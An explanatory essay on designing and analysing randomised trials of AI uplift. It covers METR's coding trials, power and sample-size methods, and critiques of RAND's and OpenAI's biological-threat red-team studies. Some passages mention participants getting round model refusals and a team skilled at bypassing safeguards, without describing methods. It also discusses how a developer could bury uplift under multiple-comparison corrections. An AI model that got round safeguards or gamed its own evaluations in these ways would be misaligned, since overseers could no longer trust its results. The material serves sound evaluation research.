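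Developers failed to complete 13 assigned tasks and deliberately dropped another 24, most often because they proved too hard, so these tasks had no final time. The missing times could have biased the comparison, as leaving out people who never finish can. But the slowdown was 21% among developers with no accidental omissions, and the researchers found no sign that anyone dropped a task because of the condition it was assigned to.

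The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew a large, mature codebase very well. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the code and the unreliability of the AI's suggestions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of those suggestions. Becker and colleagues stress that AI may well help on smaller or less familiar projects.

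### What many tasks can and cannot buy

The published interval implies that the estimate had a standard error of about 0.079 on the log scale, and that the error for a single task had a standard deviation of about 0.62. A trial this precise has 80% power to detect a 20% time saving. With only one task per developer, it would have needed about 240 developers for the same power. With 16 developers doing one task each, it would have had 80% power only for savings of about 58% or more.

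The precision came from having 246 measurements instead of 16, and from having each developer work both with and without AI.

More tasks per person would not have made up for the small number of people, as with the ten novices who answered 206 questions. If AI's effect varies between developers with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, a sample of 16 adds a standard error of 0.075, almost as large as the error from the tasks. The interval for developers in general would then run from about 4% faster to 47% slower. The trial's own data are more reassuring. When Becker and colleagues allowed for similarities between tasks done by the same developer, the interval was about the same, and it was somewhat wider when they resampled developers as well as tasks. But 16 people are too few to estimate this variation well, especially as five of them did 46% of the tasks and one did only two.

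Becker and colleagues argue that an adjustment for developers isn't clearly necessary, because they assigned AI by task and did not pick the developers at random. That is a good reason to use the unadjusted interval for the effect on these 16 people, but a company that wants to predict the effect on its own staff needs the wider, adjusted interval.

The limit is clearest in subgroups. Only one developer reported more than 50 hours' experience with Cursor. That developer was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might turn the slowdown into a gain. After the paper came out, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, told the researchers that they had also been an experienced user. Including them reduced the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

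### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR again randomised tasks, but recruited from a wider range of projects and cut the pay to $50 an hour. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when allowed to use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

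Neither saving is statistically significant, but the change since the first trial may be. Assuming the first estimate and the one for the returning developers are independent, the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31% (interval 5% to 50%). This estimate is rough because it compares ten developers with the original 16.

METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the current effect despite the larger number of tasks, mainly because developers were reluctant to work without AI, and the lower pay probably made them more so. The time records had also become less reliable. Many developers now used agents, AI systems that carry out a task largely on their own, and worked on something else while they waited, so some found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. A person who supervises three agents at once may take longer over each task and still get more done in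 a day, in which case time per task is the wrong outcome to measure.

METR is therefore considering shorter and more intensive trials, higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks that the researchers choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and power would be lower. If developers' average log times varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 after allowing for forecasts, METR would have needed about 42 developers with this design, each doing the same number of tasks as before, to match the precision of its first trial. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, which requires no one to work without AI but gives up randomisation.

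METR believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than its first trial found, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Larger estimates depend on stronger assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree. The calculation starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Becker and colleagues had rejected lines of code as an outcome because AI can make code longer without making it do more. The size of the speed-up for experienced developers will remain unknown until someone runs a randomised trial that heavy users of AI will join.

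### Speed against accuracy

A time saving means little unless the work is equally good. METR's first trial largely ensured equal quality, because developers kept working until their code met the project's standards, and the reported time included corrections after review. Most trials have no such check, and many give every participant the same fixed amount of time.

A fixed session can hide or exaggerate a time saving. The table assumes a typical task time of 6 hours without AI and 4 hours with it, a σ of 0.7, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power.

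| What researchers record | Control arm | AI arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within 3 hours | 16% | 34% | about 88 |
| Success within 6 hours | 50% | 72% | about 74 |
| Success within 12 hours | 84% | 94% | about 141 |
| Every participant's finishing time | 6 hours | 4 hours | about 47 |

The same tool appears to double the success rate in a short session and to raise it by about an eighth in a long one. If participants have to stay until the end, those who finish early may polish their answers, which converts some of the time saved into a higher score. Recording when each person first has a complete answer, as well as the final score, distinguishes the time saved from the gain in score.

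When participants can stop whenever they like, quick wrong answers look like time savings. If controls submit after 80 minutes and 75% of them are right, while people with AI submit after 50 minutes and only 50% are right, a comparison of times shows a saving of 38%. Comparing times only among correct answers is as misleading as comparing them only among finishers.

One remedy is to measure the time to a correct answer. Participants who submit a wrong answer go back to work with the clock still running, as in the laboratory trial. This requires fast grading, such as an automatic test. It also tells participants when they are wrong, which a real user may never learn. Some will use this feedback to guess until they pass. Researchers can discourage guessing by limiting submissions or adding time for each wrong one.

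When people can submit only once, researchers can use a restricted mean that assigns the cut-off time to every wrong answer. They should not treat wrong answers as censored, since that assumes these people were as likely as anyone else to succeed later. With a cut-off of 120 minutes, the example gives averages of 90 minutes for the controls and 85 for the AI arm, so nearly all of the apparent saving disappears. With a cut-off of 240 minutes, the averages are 120 and 145, so the AI arm does worse. The two arms are equal at a cut-off of 140 minutes. Because the result depends on the cut-off, researchers should set it before the trial, according to how much time an error would waste in practice.

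Researchers who cannot agree on how much accuracy to trade for time can rank accuracy above time instead. They compare each person in the AI arm with each control. The more accurate answer wins, and if both are equally accurate, the faster one wins. If AI makes no difference, each arm should win about half of the comparisons that are not ties. This rule stops a fast wrong answer from beating a slow correct one, but it gives a tiny gain in accuracy priority over any saving of time. It therefore suits misuse studies better than studies of office work. A misuse plan that fails is harmless however quickly someone wrote it, whereas an office manager might accept a few more typing errors for half the hours.

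## Calculating the sample size and the smallest detectable effect

Designers can choose the smallest effect that matters and calculate how many people the trial needs. They can also start from the number of people they can recruit and calculate the smallest detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that would produce a statistically significant result with a stated power, usually 80%. The second calculation is often more useful in trials of experts, because the supply of experts limits the sample before planning begins.

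### The steps in order

Suppose graders mark a report from 0 to 100, and the researchers plan a two-sided 5% test with 80% power.

1. **Choose one primary outcome.** *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to name a single outcome and its smallest detectable effect before the trial starts. It also warns that testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times the sample of the main comparison. In the example, the outcome is the average mark.
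2. **Find the control arm's success rate or standard deviation.** The best source is an earlier trial with similar people, tasks and graders. Here the standard deviation is 20 points.
3. **State the smallest effect that matters.** The researchers decide that a gain of 12 points would change their decision, which makes d = 0.6.
4. **Compute.** The basic formula gives 44 people per arm.
5. **Check with a method suited to small samples.** The exact calculation for a t-test gives 45.
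6. **Allow for dropout.** If 10% will leave and the analysis will omit them, the trial must recruit 45/0.9, or 50 per arm.
7. **Repeat under worse assumptions.** With a standard deviation of 25 points and 15% leaving, the trial needs 83 per arm. If the researchers still recruit only 50, power falls to about 59%.

A designer who can enrol 50 people per arm but not 83 should say so in the plan, because readers will otherwise assume the trial has the stated 80% power.

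The calculation also has to match the rule that the researchers will use to declare uplift, which may be stricter than a significance test. In their study of 527 participants, Gupta and colleagues required an increase to be both statistically significant and at least 10% of the score's range. Setting the 10% in advance was good practice, but the rule applies it to the observed increase. If the true increase is exactly 10%, the observed increase will be below 10% about half the time, however many people take part. On a 100-point scale with a standard error of 4 points, the true increase would have to be about 13.4 points for the observed increase to have an 80% chance of reaching 10 in a single comparison. Gupta and colleagues also required the same result for plans that people wrote from scratch and for plans that they revised. If the two comparisons were independent, a model with a true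 increase of exactly 10% in both would meet the 10% requirement in both only about a quarter of the time on any one score.

### Differences in scores

The table gives the smallest detectable d at 80% power and a 5% significance level.

| People per arm | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.72 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 75 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
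| 150 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

These figures come from the noncentral t distribution, which describes how the t statistic (the observed difference divided by its estimated standard error) varies when there is a real effect. The basic formula ignores the error in estimating the standard deviation. This error is large with five people per arm, and accounting for it raises the two-sided threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.31. The smallest detectable d is 2.02, compared with 1.77 under the basic formula. With 25 people per arm, the two methods differ by only about 0.02 in d.

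With five people per arm, a two-sided test will reliably find an effect only if the average participant with AI outscores about 98% of the controls. With ten per arm, the figure is about 91%. Effects that large occur, for example, when controls can barely attempt a task, but a designer should not count on them among experts who can already do most of the task.

If the arms differ in size, the equivalent number per arm is 2/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). For example, arms of 4 and 8 give about the same power as two arms of 5.3. The table also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve with the same spread in both arms. If task times are skewed, designers can use their logarithms, as in the formulas for time.

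### Success rates and exact tests

The next table shows how high the AI arm's success rate must be for a one-sided 5% test to have 80% power, given each of two control rates. It gives the result first by the simple formula and then with Fisher's exact test, which is the usual choice when successes are few.

| People per arm | Control 10%, formula | Control 10%, Fisher | Control 50%, formula | Control 50%, Fisher |
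|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 93% | none | none |
| 10 | 56% | 68% | 94% | over 99% |
| 25 | 38% | 43% | 81% | 85% |
| 50 | 29% | 31% | 73% | 75% |
| 75 | 25% | 27% | 70% | 71% |
| 150 | 20% | 21% | 64% | 65% |

"None" means the trial would have less than 80% power even if everyone in the AI arm succeeded. From 25 people upwards, the Fisher columns use a standard correction that adds roughly 2/(p₂ − p₁) people per arm to the formula's answer, which is about 7 people when the difference is 28 points and 20 when it is 10 points.

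Fisher's test needs more people because successes come in whole numbers. Suppose each arm has 20 people, and 13 succeed with AI and 7 without. The p-value is the chance that a random split of the 40 people, 20 of whom succeeded, would put at least 13 successes in the AI arm. That chance is 5.6%, just above the 5% threshold. One more success in the AI arm would lower the p-value to 2.8%, with no possible result in between. Because of these gaps, the test's false-positive rate is usually below the 5% the researchers chose, which reduces its power. When AI has no effect, the rate in this trial is only about 2% if half of all participants succeed, and less than 1% if a tenth do.

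Barnard's test fixes only the size of each arm and lets the total number of successes vary. For each success rate the two arms could share, it calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The p-value is the highest of these probabilities. Because the total can vary, more results are possible, so the steps between p-values are smaller and the false positive rate can come closer to the 5% limit. For 13 successes against 7, the usual version of the test gives a p-value of 4.0%.

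Barnard's test gains its extra power by assuming that participants are independent draws with the same chance of success. Fisher's test can rely on random assignment alone, because if AI makes no difference to anyone, the same people would have succeeded in either arm and the total number of successes is fixed. Either test is defensible, but the researchers must choose before they see the data, since results like 13 against 7 are significant under only one of them.

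### Power by simulation

No simple formula gives the sample size for a trial that combines a multi-stage task, participants of mixed ability, imperfect graders and dropouts. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) notes that sample-size calculation is difficult for people without statistical training, and that most traditional tools lack the flexibility for non-standard designs. Simulation can handle these cases. The designer writes a program that generates a trial's data under stated assumptions and runs the planned analysis, repeats this thousands of times, and estimates power as the share of runs that give a significant result.

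Suppose 20 experts per arm attempt a task with three required stages. The stronger half fail each stage 10% of the time, and the other half fail 30% of the time. AI halves both failure rates. Graders misjudge 5% of results, and 10% of experts drop out and count as failures.

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    for each of the 20 experts in each arm:
        pick "strong" or "ordinary" with equal chance
        fail = 0.10 if strong, 0.30 if ordinary
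        if in the AI arm: fail = fail / 2
        result = success if the expert passes all 3 stages
        with chance 0.05: reverse the result        (grading error)
        with chance 0.10: set the result to failure (dropout)
    run a one-sided Fisher's exact test
    if p <= 0.05: add 1 to the count
power = count / 10,000
```

This example is simple enough to solve exactly, so the figures in the table contain no simulation error. A simulation of ten thousand runs would usually come within one percentage point of them.

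| Assumptions | Control success | AI success | Power, Fisher | Power, Barnard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and skill only | 54% | 74% | 26% | 32% |
| With grading errors and dropout | 48% | 64% | 16% | 23% |
| The same, but AI makes every expert pass every stage | 48% | 86% | 75% | 79% |

The simple formula gives 38% power for the first row, but accounting for Fisher's test, grading errors and dropout lowers the trial's power to 16%. Even with a perfect AI system, power would be below 80%, because dropouts and wrong grades keep the recorded success rate in the AI arm below 86%. The trial would need about 125 experts per arm to detect the realistic effect with Fisher's test.

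The designer can now change one line at a time to see which change helps most. Removing the grading errors and dropout raises power by only ten percentage points, so better administration alone won't give this design enough power. Replacing the pass/fail outcome with a graded score might. With 20 people per arm, a one-sided t-test can detect a d of 0.80. Another simulation, using the rubric instead of the pass mark, is needed to estimate whether AI has that large an effect on the score.

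Before trusting the program, the designer should also run it with the AI effect set to zero. No more than 5% of the results should then be significant. A higher share means the planned analysis produces too many false positives, often because it treats related observations as independent.

The power estimated by a simulation depends on the effect it assumes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a simulation for a study in which people compared labels written by an AI pipeline with labels written by humans. The simulation accounted for clustering in the ratings and estimated power above 99% with about 20 fully rated concepts, but it assumed the difference that the study had already observed. A large observed difference almost always gives high power in such a calculation, so the result does not show whether the study could have detected a smaller difference that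 still mattered.

### Why pilots mislead

A small pilot is a poor source for the assumptions in a sample-size calculation because its estimates are imprecise. Suppose a pilot with five people in each arm gives a standard deviation of 20 points. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.68 to 1.92 times the estimate, or from about 13.5 to 38 points. A designer who wants to detect a 10-point gain with a one-sided test would calculate 50 people per arm from the pilot, but the trial could need anywhere from 23 to 182.

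A pilot with ten people underestimates the standard deviation about 57% of the time, which makes the planned trial too small. To guard against this, researchers can plan with a value that the true standard deviation has only a 20% chance of exceeding. After a pilot with ten people, that means multiplying the estimate by 1.32, which raises the required sample by 74%. After a pilot with 30 people, the multiplier is 1.14 and the sample rises by about 30%.

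The effect observed in a pilot is an even worse guide. With five people per arm, an observed d has a standard error of at least 0.63, so an observed effect of 0.8 is compatible with no effect or with one more than twice as large. Researchers are also more likely to run a full trial when the pilot looks promising, so the pilots that lead to full trials tend to overestimate the effect. Published results have a similar problem. *Principles and Guidelines* reports that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original studies did. A trial planned around a published effect could therefore need more than four times the calculated sample.

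The Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, which had five people per arm, shows how much the required sample size can depend on the choice of outcome. Employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure in which bacteria produce a protein, and those in the AI arm used ChatGPT o1. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, and anyone who failed could try a second time. A laboratory test then checked whether those who finished had made the protein. The last column applies the simple formula with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, assuming the pilot's rates are the true ones.

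| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | One-sided p-value (Fisher) | People per arm for a full trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 | about 16 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 | about 62 |
| Test confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 | about 75 |

A trial planned from the first row would have 16 people per arm. If the rates in the last row were the true ones, that trial would have about 31% power to detect an effect on the confirmed product. None of the rates is measured precisely. One success in five is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 72%, and three in five with 15% to 95%. The pilot could have reached significance only with results at least as extreme as 4 successes against 0 or 5 against 1. If the first row's rates were exactly right, it had about a 14% chance of doing so.

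Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest instead making the AI arm about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. They reason that if this chance is 1%, researchers want to see successes that occur about 1% of the time, so the arm should have about 100 people. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success, and a 95% chance requires about 300. A single success is also weak evidence about AI if nobody knows how often controls succeed. Even if no control ever succeeded, a trial would need about 670 people per arm to have 80% power to show with Fisher's test that a 1% success rate in the AI arm was higher.

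Their advice on choosing the task is more useful. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, because the pilot's task was too easy to show much difference. Such a task leaves plenty of room for uplift, provided that people with AI can complete it. Otherwise, the trial ends up with a handful of successes in each arm, as the laboratory trial of 153 novices did.

Pilots are good at exposing practical faults. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends using them to check that participants understand the instructions, graders agree, scores do not bunch at either end of the scale, and the equipment works. At Los Alamos, early trials with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak showed that it kept telling people to press red buttons that did not exist, the kind of problem a pilot with ten participants is large enough to find.

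A pilot can show that the planned study is too small. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), which tested AI models, not people, had 465 pieces of code to review. For each of its three models, the required sample size extrapolated from the pilot was larger. The researchers therefore replaced the significance test for their main hypothesis with a requirement that the effect be in the same direction for all three models. They were right to admit the shortfall, but the new criterion is lenient. If there were no effect and the models' errors were independent, all three estimates would be in the predicted direction one time in eight, and more often if the models made similar errors on the same code.

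### When people work in teams

People in the same team share ideas, mistakes and a leader, so their results resemble each other. If researchers assign whole teams to an arm, the team is the unit that chance has allocated, and the analysis has to respect that. When each member receives a separate score, the required number of people grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people per team and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two members of the same team. For teams of three with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2, so 60 people per arm provide as much information as 30 who work alone. The smallest detectable d for a one-sided test rises from about 0.45 to 0.64. If the researchers analyse the 60 scores in each arm as independent, their nominal 5% test will produce false positives about 12% of the time.

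When each team hands in one joint piece of work, n in the formulas is the number of teams. This reduces power less than the smaller n suggests if the joint score behaves like an average of the members' abilities. The average for three unrelated people has a third of the variance of one person's ability, which exactly offsets having a third as many scores. The loss of power is greater if one bad early decision can ruin the whole team's plan.

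Clusters can also arise without formal teams. If everyone in the Monday session uses AI and no one in the Tuesday session does, anything unusual about Monday looks like an effect of AI, and each arm contains only one cluster. Assigning people to arms within each session avoids this. Results from the same person or the same item also form clusters. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* points out that pooling its three models' results would triple the apparent sample size but add far less information, because some code is hard to review whichever model does it.

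Designers rarely know ρ in advance, and a trial with few teams cannot estimate it well. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers report it after every clustered trial so that later designers can base their calculations on data. Until such estimates are available, it is sensible to calculate the sample size for several values of ρ, including a high one.

### RAND's 2024 study

The best-known uplift study with teams is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a red-team exercise in which researchers played attackers. Mouton, Lucas and Guest recruited 45 researchers from RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and put them in 15 teams of three. Over seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member, each team wrote a plan for a fictional attack but did not carry out any part of it.

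The main comparison used 12 teams, three for each of four scenarios. The suggested make-up of a team was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone with experience of language models. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and AI model A, and one had the internet and AI model B. Four experts in biology and four in security scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and then scored it again. A plan's viability was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores, so a very low score on either one pulled viability down sharply.

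| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which was 0.22 points below the four teams with only the internet (p = 0.64). Neither model's teams differed significantly from the internet-only teams (p = 0.87 for A and 0.25 for B). Those comparisons had four teams on each side, enough to detect only effects of about d = 2.4 or larger.

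Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 points. That is roughly the smallest *observed* difference that would have counted as significant. Based on the scores in the table, the standard error of the main difference was about 0.46 points, and with so few teams a difference had to exceed about 2.2 standard errors, or 1.03 points, to be significant. If the *true* difference had been 1.0, the study would have found a significant difference only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference had to be about 1.4 points, and even that figure depends on a standard deviation estimated from 12 teams.

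They also underestimate the sample needed to detect a difference of 0.22, which they put at ten times the size of their own. Based on the same scores, ten times as many teams would give about 34% power. Reaching 80% would take about 33 times as many, or roughly 400 teams and 1,200 people.

A difference of 0.22 points on this scale is too small to need detecting, and the study is more informative about large effects than its size suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.25 to 0.80, so an advantage of more than 0.8 points is hard to reconcile with the data. Adding 0.8 to the internet-only average would still give a score in the range defined as having multiple flaws. Regardless of how the arms compare, none of the 15 plans reached the satisfactory range, which starts at 7.

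That alone is far from enough to support the report's conclusion that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. Teams found that model A refused many detailed questions, so the study measured models with their safeguards on. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledge that the participants may not have represented real attackers well. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that because of the study's limitations, policymakers should not treat its findings as conclusive and should use them mainly to shape future research.

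The scores of the three extra teams, which all had access to a model and worked on scenario 3, suggest why the comparison was so imprecise. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. A third, of people skilled at getting round models' safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Its score is not fully comparable, because only four experts marked it and they skipped the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs, the team also seems to have succeeded because it read the scientific literature carefully, not because it had the model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a team probably mattered much more than whether it had a model. They recommend using more teams and matching their skills better. Matching could be cheaper than recruiting more teams, and if it halved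 the standard deviation between teams, it would increase power as much as recruiting four times as many.

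## Many comparisons in one small trial: OpenAI's study of experts and students

In January 2024, the same month that RAND published its study of 15 teams, OpenAI published one with more participants and many more outcomes. Its researchers tested so many differences that they needed stricter thresholds to avoid false positives. None of the gains was significant at those thresholds, although a single test of overall accuracy would have shown a significant gain.

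### The design

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. In each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. Everyone did five research tasks in random order, one for each stage of producing a biological threat. The tasks concerned different agents, so nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and only two of the 100 participants ran out of time.

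The researchers recorded five measures on every task. Graders scored accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10, without knowing which arm an answer came from. The other two measures were the time taken and the participant's own rating of the difficulty. One outside specialist graded each answer, a second confirmed the scores, and an AI model checked them again. The second specialist did not grade independently, so the procedure could catch mistakes but not measure how reliable the grading was.

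Participants who missed a basic step got no points for more advanced steps in the same part of the task. As Walsh pointed out, someone who made one early mistake could score about as low as someone who got nothing right.

The experts in the AI arm used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get round its refusals. A text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. About half the students used language models every day, while very few experts did. The cohorts therefore differed in skill, experience with language models and the model they used, so a comparison between them cannot separate the effects of these three differences.

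### The results

Averaged over the five tasks, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students gained 0.25 points. On completeness, experts gained 0.82 points and students 0.41. OpenAI warned that the completeness gains might partly reflect the length of AI-written answers, since people working from the internet do not always write down every detail they find. Innovation scores were low in all groups. The researchers found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time, and no significant difference in how hard people thought the tasks were.

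The researchers also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, the level they considered concerning. More people reached this threshold with GPT-4 on almost every task, but Barnard's test found no significant difference on any task. This analysis had very little power, even before any correction for multiple comparisons and apart from the power usually lost through pass/fail scoring. If 4% of controls reach the threshold on a task, a trial with 25 people per arm needs about 28% of the AI arm to reach it for 80% power, using the simple formula. The researchers then compared the number of tasks on which each person reached the threshold. The experts' gain was again not significant, though OpenAI described the effect sizes as moderately large. A threshold of 7 gave similar results, and too few people scored 9 or 10 for those thresholds to be useful.

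### How false alarms accumulate

For the main analysis, OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each measure, each task and each cohort. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests. With α at 5%, these would produce 2.5 false positives on average if GPT-4 had no effect on any measure.

Statisticians call the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests the family-wise error rate. For m independent tests, *MultipleTesting.com*, a guide for life scientists, gives it as

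family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^m

If 50 independent tests are each run at the 5% level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 92%. Tests on the same people are usually correlated, which lowers that chance. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, warns that testing several correlated outcomes still raises it above the 5% for a single test.

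The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. Researchers divide α by the number of tests and call a result significant only if its p-value is below that threshold. The chance of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the correction keeps it at or below α however the tests are related. *Etymologia* (2015), a short history of the term, notes that critics consider the correction too conservative, especially with many tests.

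The table shows its effect with 25 people per arm, using the basic formula for a one-sided test with 80% power.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive without correction, if independent | Threshold for each test after correction | Smallest detectable d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.025 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| 25 | 72% | 0.002 | 1.05 |
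| 50 | 92% | 0.001 | 1.11 |

OpenAI does not state how many comparisons it corrected for. If it corrected for all 50, the study could reliably detect only effects larger than one standard deviation on any one task. To bring the smallest detectable effect back to 0.70 standard deviations, OpenAI would have needed two and a half times as many people, or about 250. It had kept the sample small partly to limit how many people saw dangerous information.

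Correcting for multiple comparisons also gives a developer that wants to release a model an incentive to measure more outcomes, because each added outcome makes uplift harder to detect on all the others. The developer could measure many outcomes, correct for all of them, and truthfully report that nothing was significant. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and it volunteered that a different analysis would have given a different answer. But readers used to drug trials, where the company usually hopes to find an effect, may wrongly assume that a stricter correction is always more cautious.

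### Holm's method and the choice of family

Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer significant results. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, describes the steps. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest, then compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. They stop at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

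Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.01 for all five, so only the first is significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three are significant and the fourth fails. But Holm's method starts by comparing the smallest p-value with Bonferroni's threshold, and stops if that test fails. Since none of OpenAI's tests passed Bonferroni's threshold, none could have passed Holm's with the same list of tests.

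Both methods depend on which tests researchers count as one family. *Binding-Motivated Contextuality* (2026), a plan for an experiment on perception and judgement, gives an example in which the main test has a p-value of 0.02. If the family also includes two secondary tests with large p-values, the main result fails, because 0.02 is above 0.05/3. If one of the secondary tests had a p-value of 0.01 instead, the main result would face a threshold of 0.025 and pass, even though the evidence on the main question is the same. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a benchmark for AI models, the significance of one result depended on how the researchers grouped the tests, and they reported three groupings to show this.

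*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), another study of language models, sensibly defines a family as the tests from which researchers could have picked the best result. If OpenAI would have announced uplift based on any one of its 50 tests, the family has 50 members. If it had committed to judging GPT-4 by average accuracy, the family would have one member per cohort, and the other tests would have been supporting detail.

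Researchers who want to see where AI helps can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, rather than the chance of getting any false positives. In the example with five p-values, it would declare four significant. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) used it because the study tested 25 combinations of human and AI personality traits on each outcome and aimed to describe a pattern. When a decision depends on whether a model gives any uplift, a single well-chosen test is easier to interpret.

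### One summary score

Averaging the tasks reduces the number of tests and also reduces noise, because a person's lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. If each of k tasks has the same standardised effect d, and scores on any two tasks have a correlation r within each arm, then

d of the average = d × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy scores in OpenAI's study had a standard deviation of 2 points on each task and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks. The five-task average would then have a standard deviation of 1.33 points, so a gain of 0.88 points would be a d of 0.66 on the average, compared with 0.44 on a single task. The one-sided p-value would be about 0.012 for the average and 0.06 for one task.

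This is why OpenAI could say in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so made no correction, "this difference would be statistically significant". OpenAI does not specify which cohort it means. Under the same assumptions, the students' gain of 0.25 points would have a p-value of about 0.25, so it must mean the experts or everyone together. If it means the experts, and used the same one-sided 5% test, the standard deviation of their average scores must have been below about 1.86 points, which makes the observed d at least 0.47. These two bounds do not depend on the assumed figures.

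The next table gives each plan's chance of detecting the experts' accuracy gain if the true gain were 0.88 points on every task.

| Plan | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| One test of average accuracy | 76% |
| Average accuracy, corrected for two cohorts | 65% |
| Average accuracy, corrected for five measures in two cohorts | 41% |
| Five separate tasks, corrected for five tests | 60% for at least one task |
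| Five separate tasks, corrected for 50 tests | 23% for at least one task |

With the same people, tasks and graders, the chance of detecting the gain ranges from less than a quarter to more than three quarters.

A summary score loses this advantage when AI helps with only one task. If GPT-4 added 2 points on one task and nothing on the other four, the average would rise by 0.4 points. A test of the average would have 28% power, while five separate tests with a Bonferroni correction would detect the gain on that task 89% of the time. An average also lets a high score on one stage offset a very low score on another, although a person has to complete every stage. The average is therefore the better primary outcome only when researchers expect moderate help at every stage.

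### Marcus's criticism

In February 2024 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in his newsletter that OpenAI had used the wrong analysis and that its results were more worrying than reassuring. The Bonferroni correction, he wrote, guards against scientists trying many unrelated comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reporting the one that worked. He said OpenAI needed no correction because it could run a single test of an obvious hypothesis, that access to a language model makes people more accurate. He called OpenAI's use of the correction the reverse of p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant) and thought it was probably inadvertent.

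He was right on the main point. OpenAI's stated aim was to learn whether GPT-4 improved access to dangerous information, and that question did not need 50 separate answers. His suggestion that the correction suits only uncorrelated tests is weaker. At a correlation of 0.3, the chance of at least one false positive in five tests is about 19%, compared with 23% for independent tests, so the correlation would have done little to reduce the need for correction. The better objection is that most of the tests did not bear on the main question.

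Marcus also noted that more experts reached the 8-point threshold with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and compared this to getting five tails in five coin flips, a 1 in 32 chance. That calculation treats the tasks as independent, but the same 50 people did all of them. If the differences had a correlation of 0.3, the AI arm would be ahead on all five tasks by chance about one time in ten.

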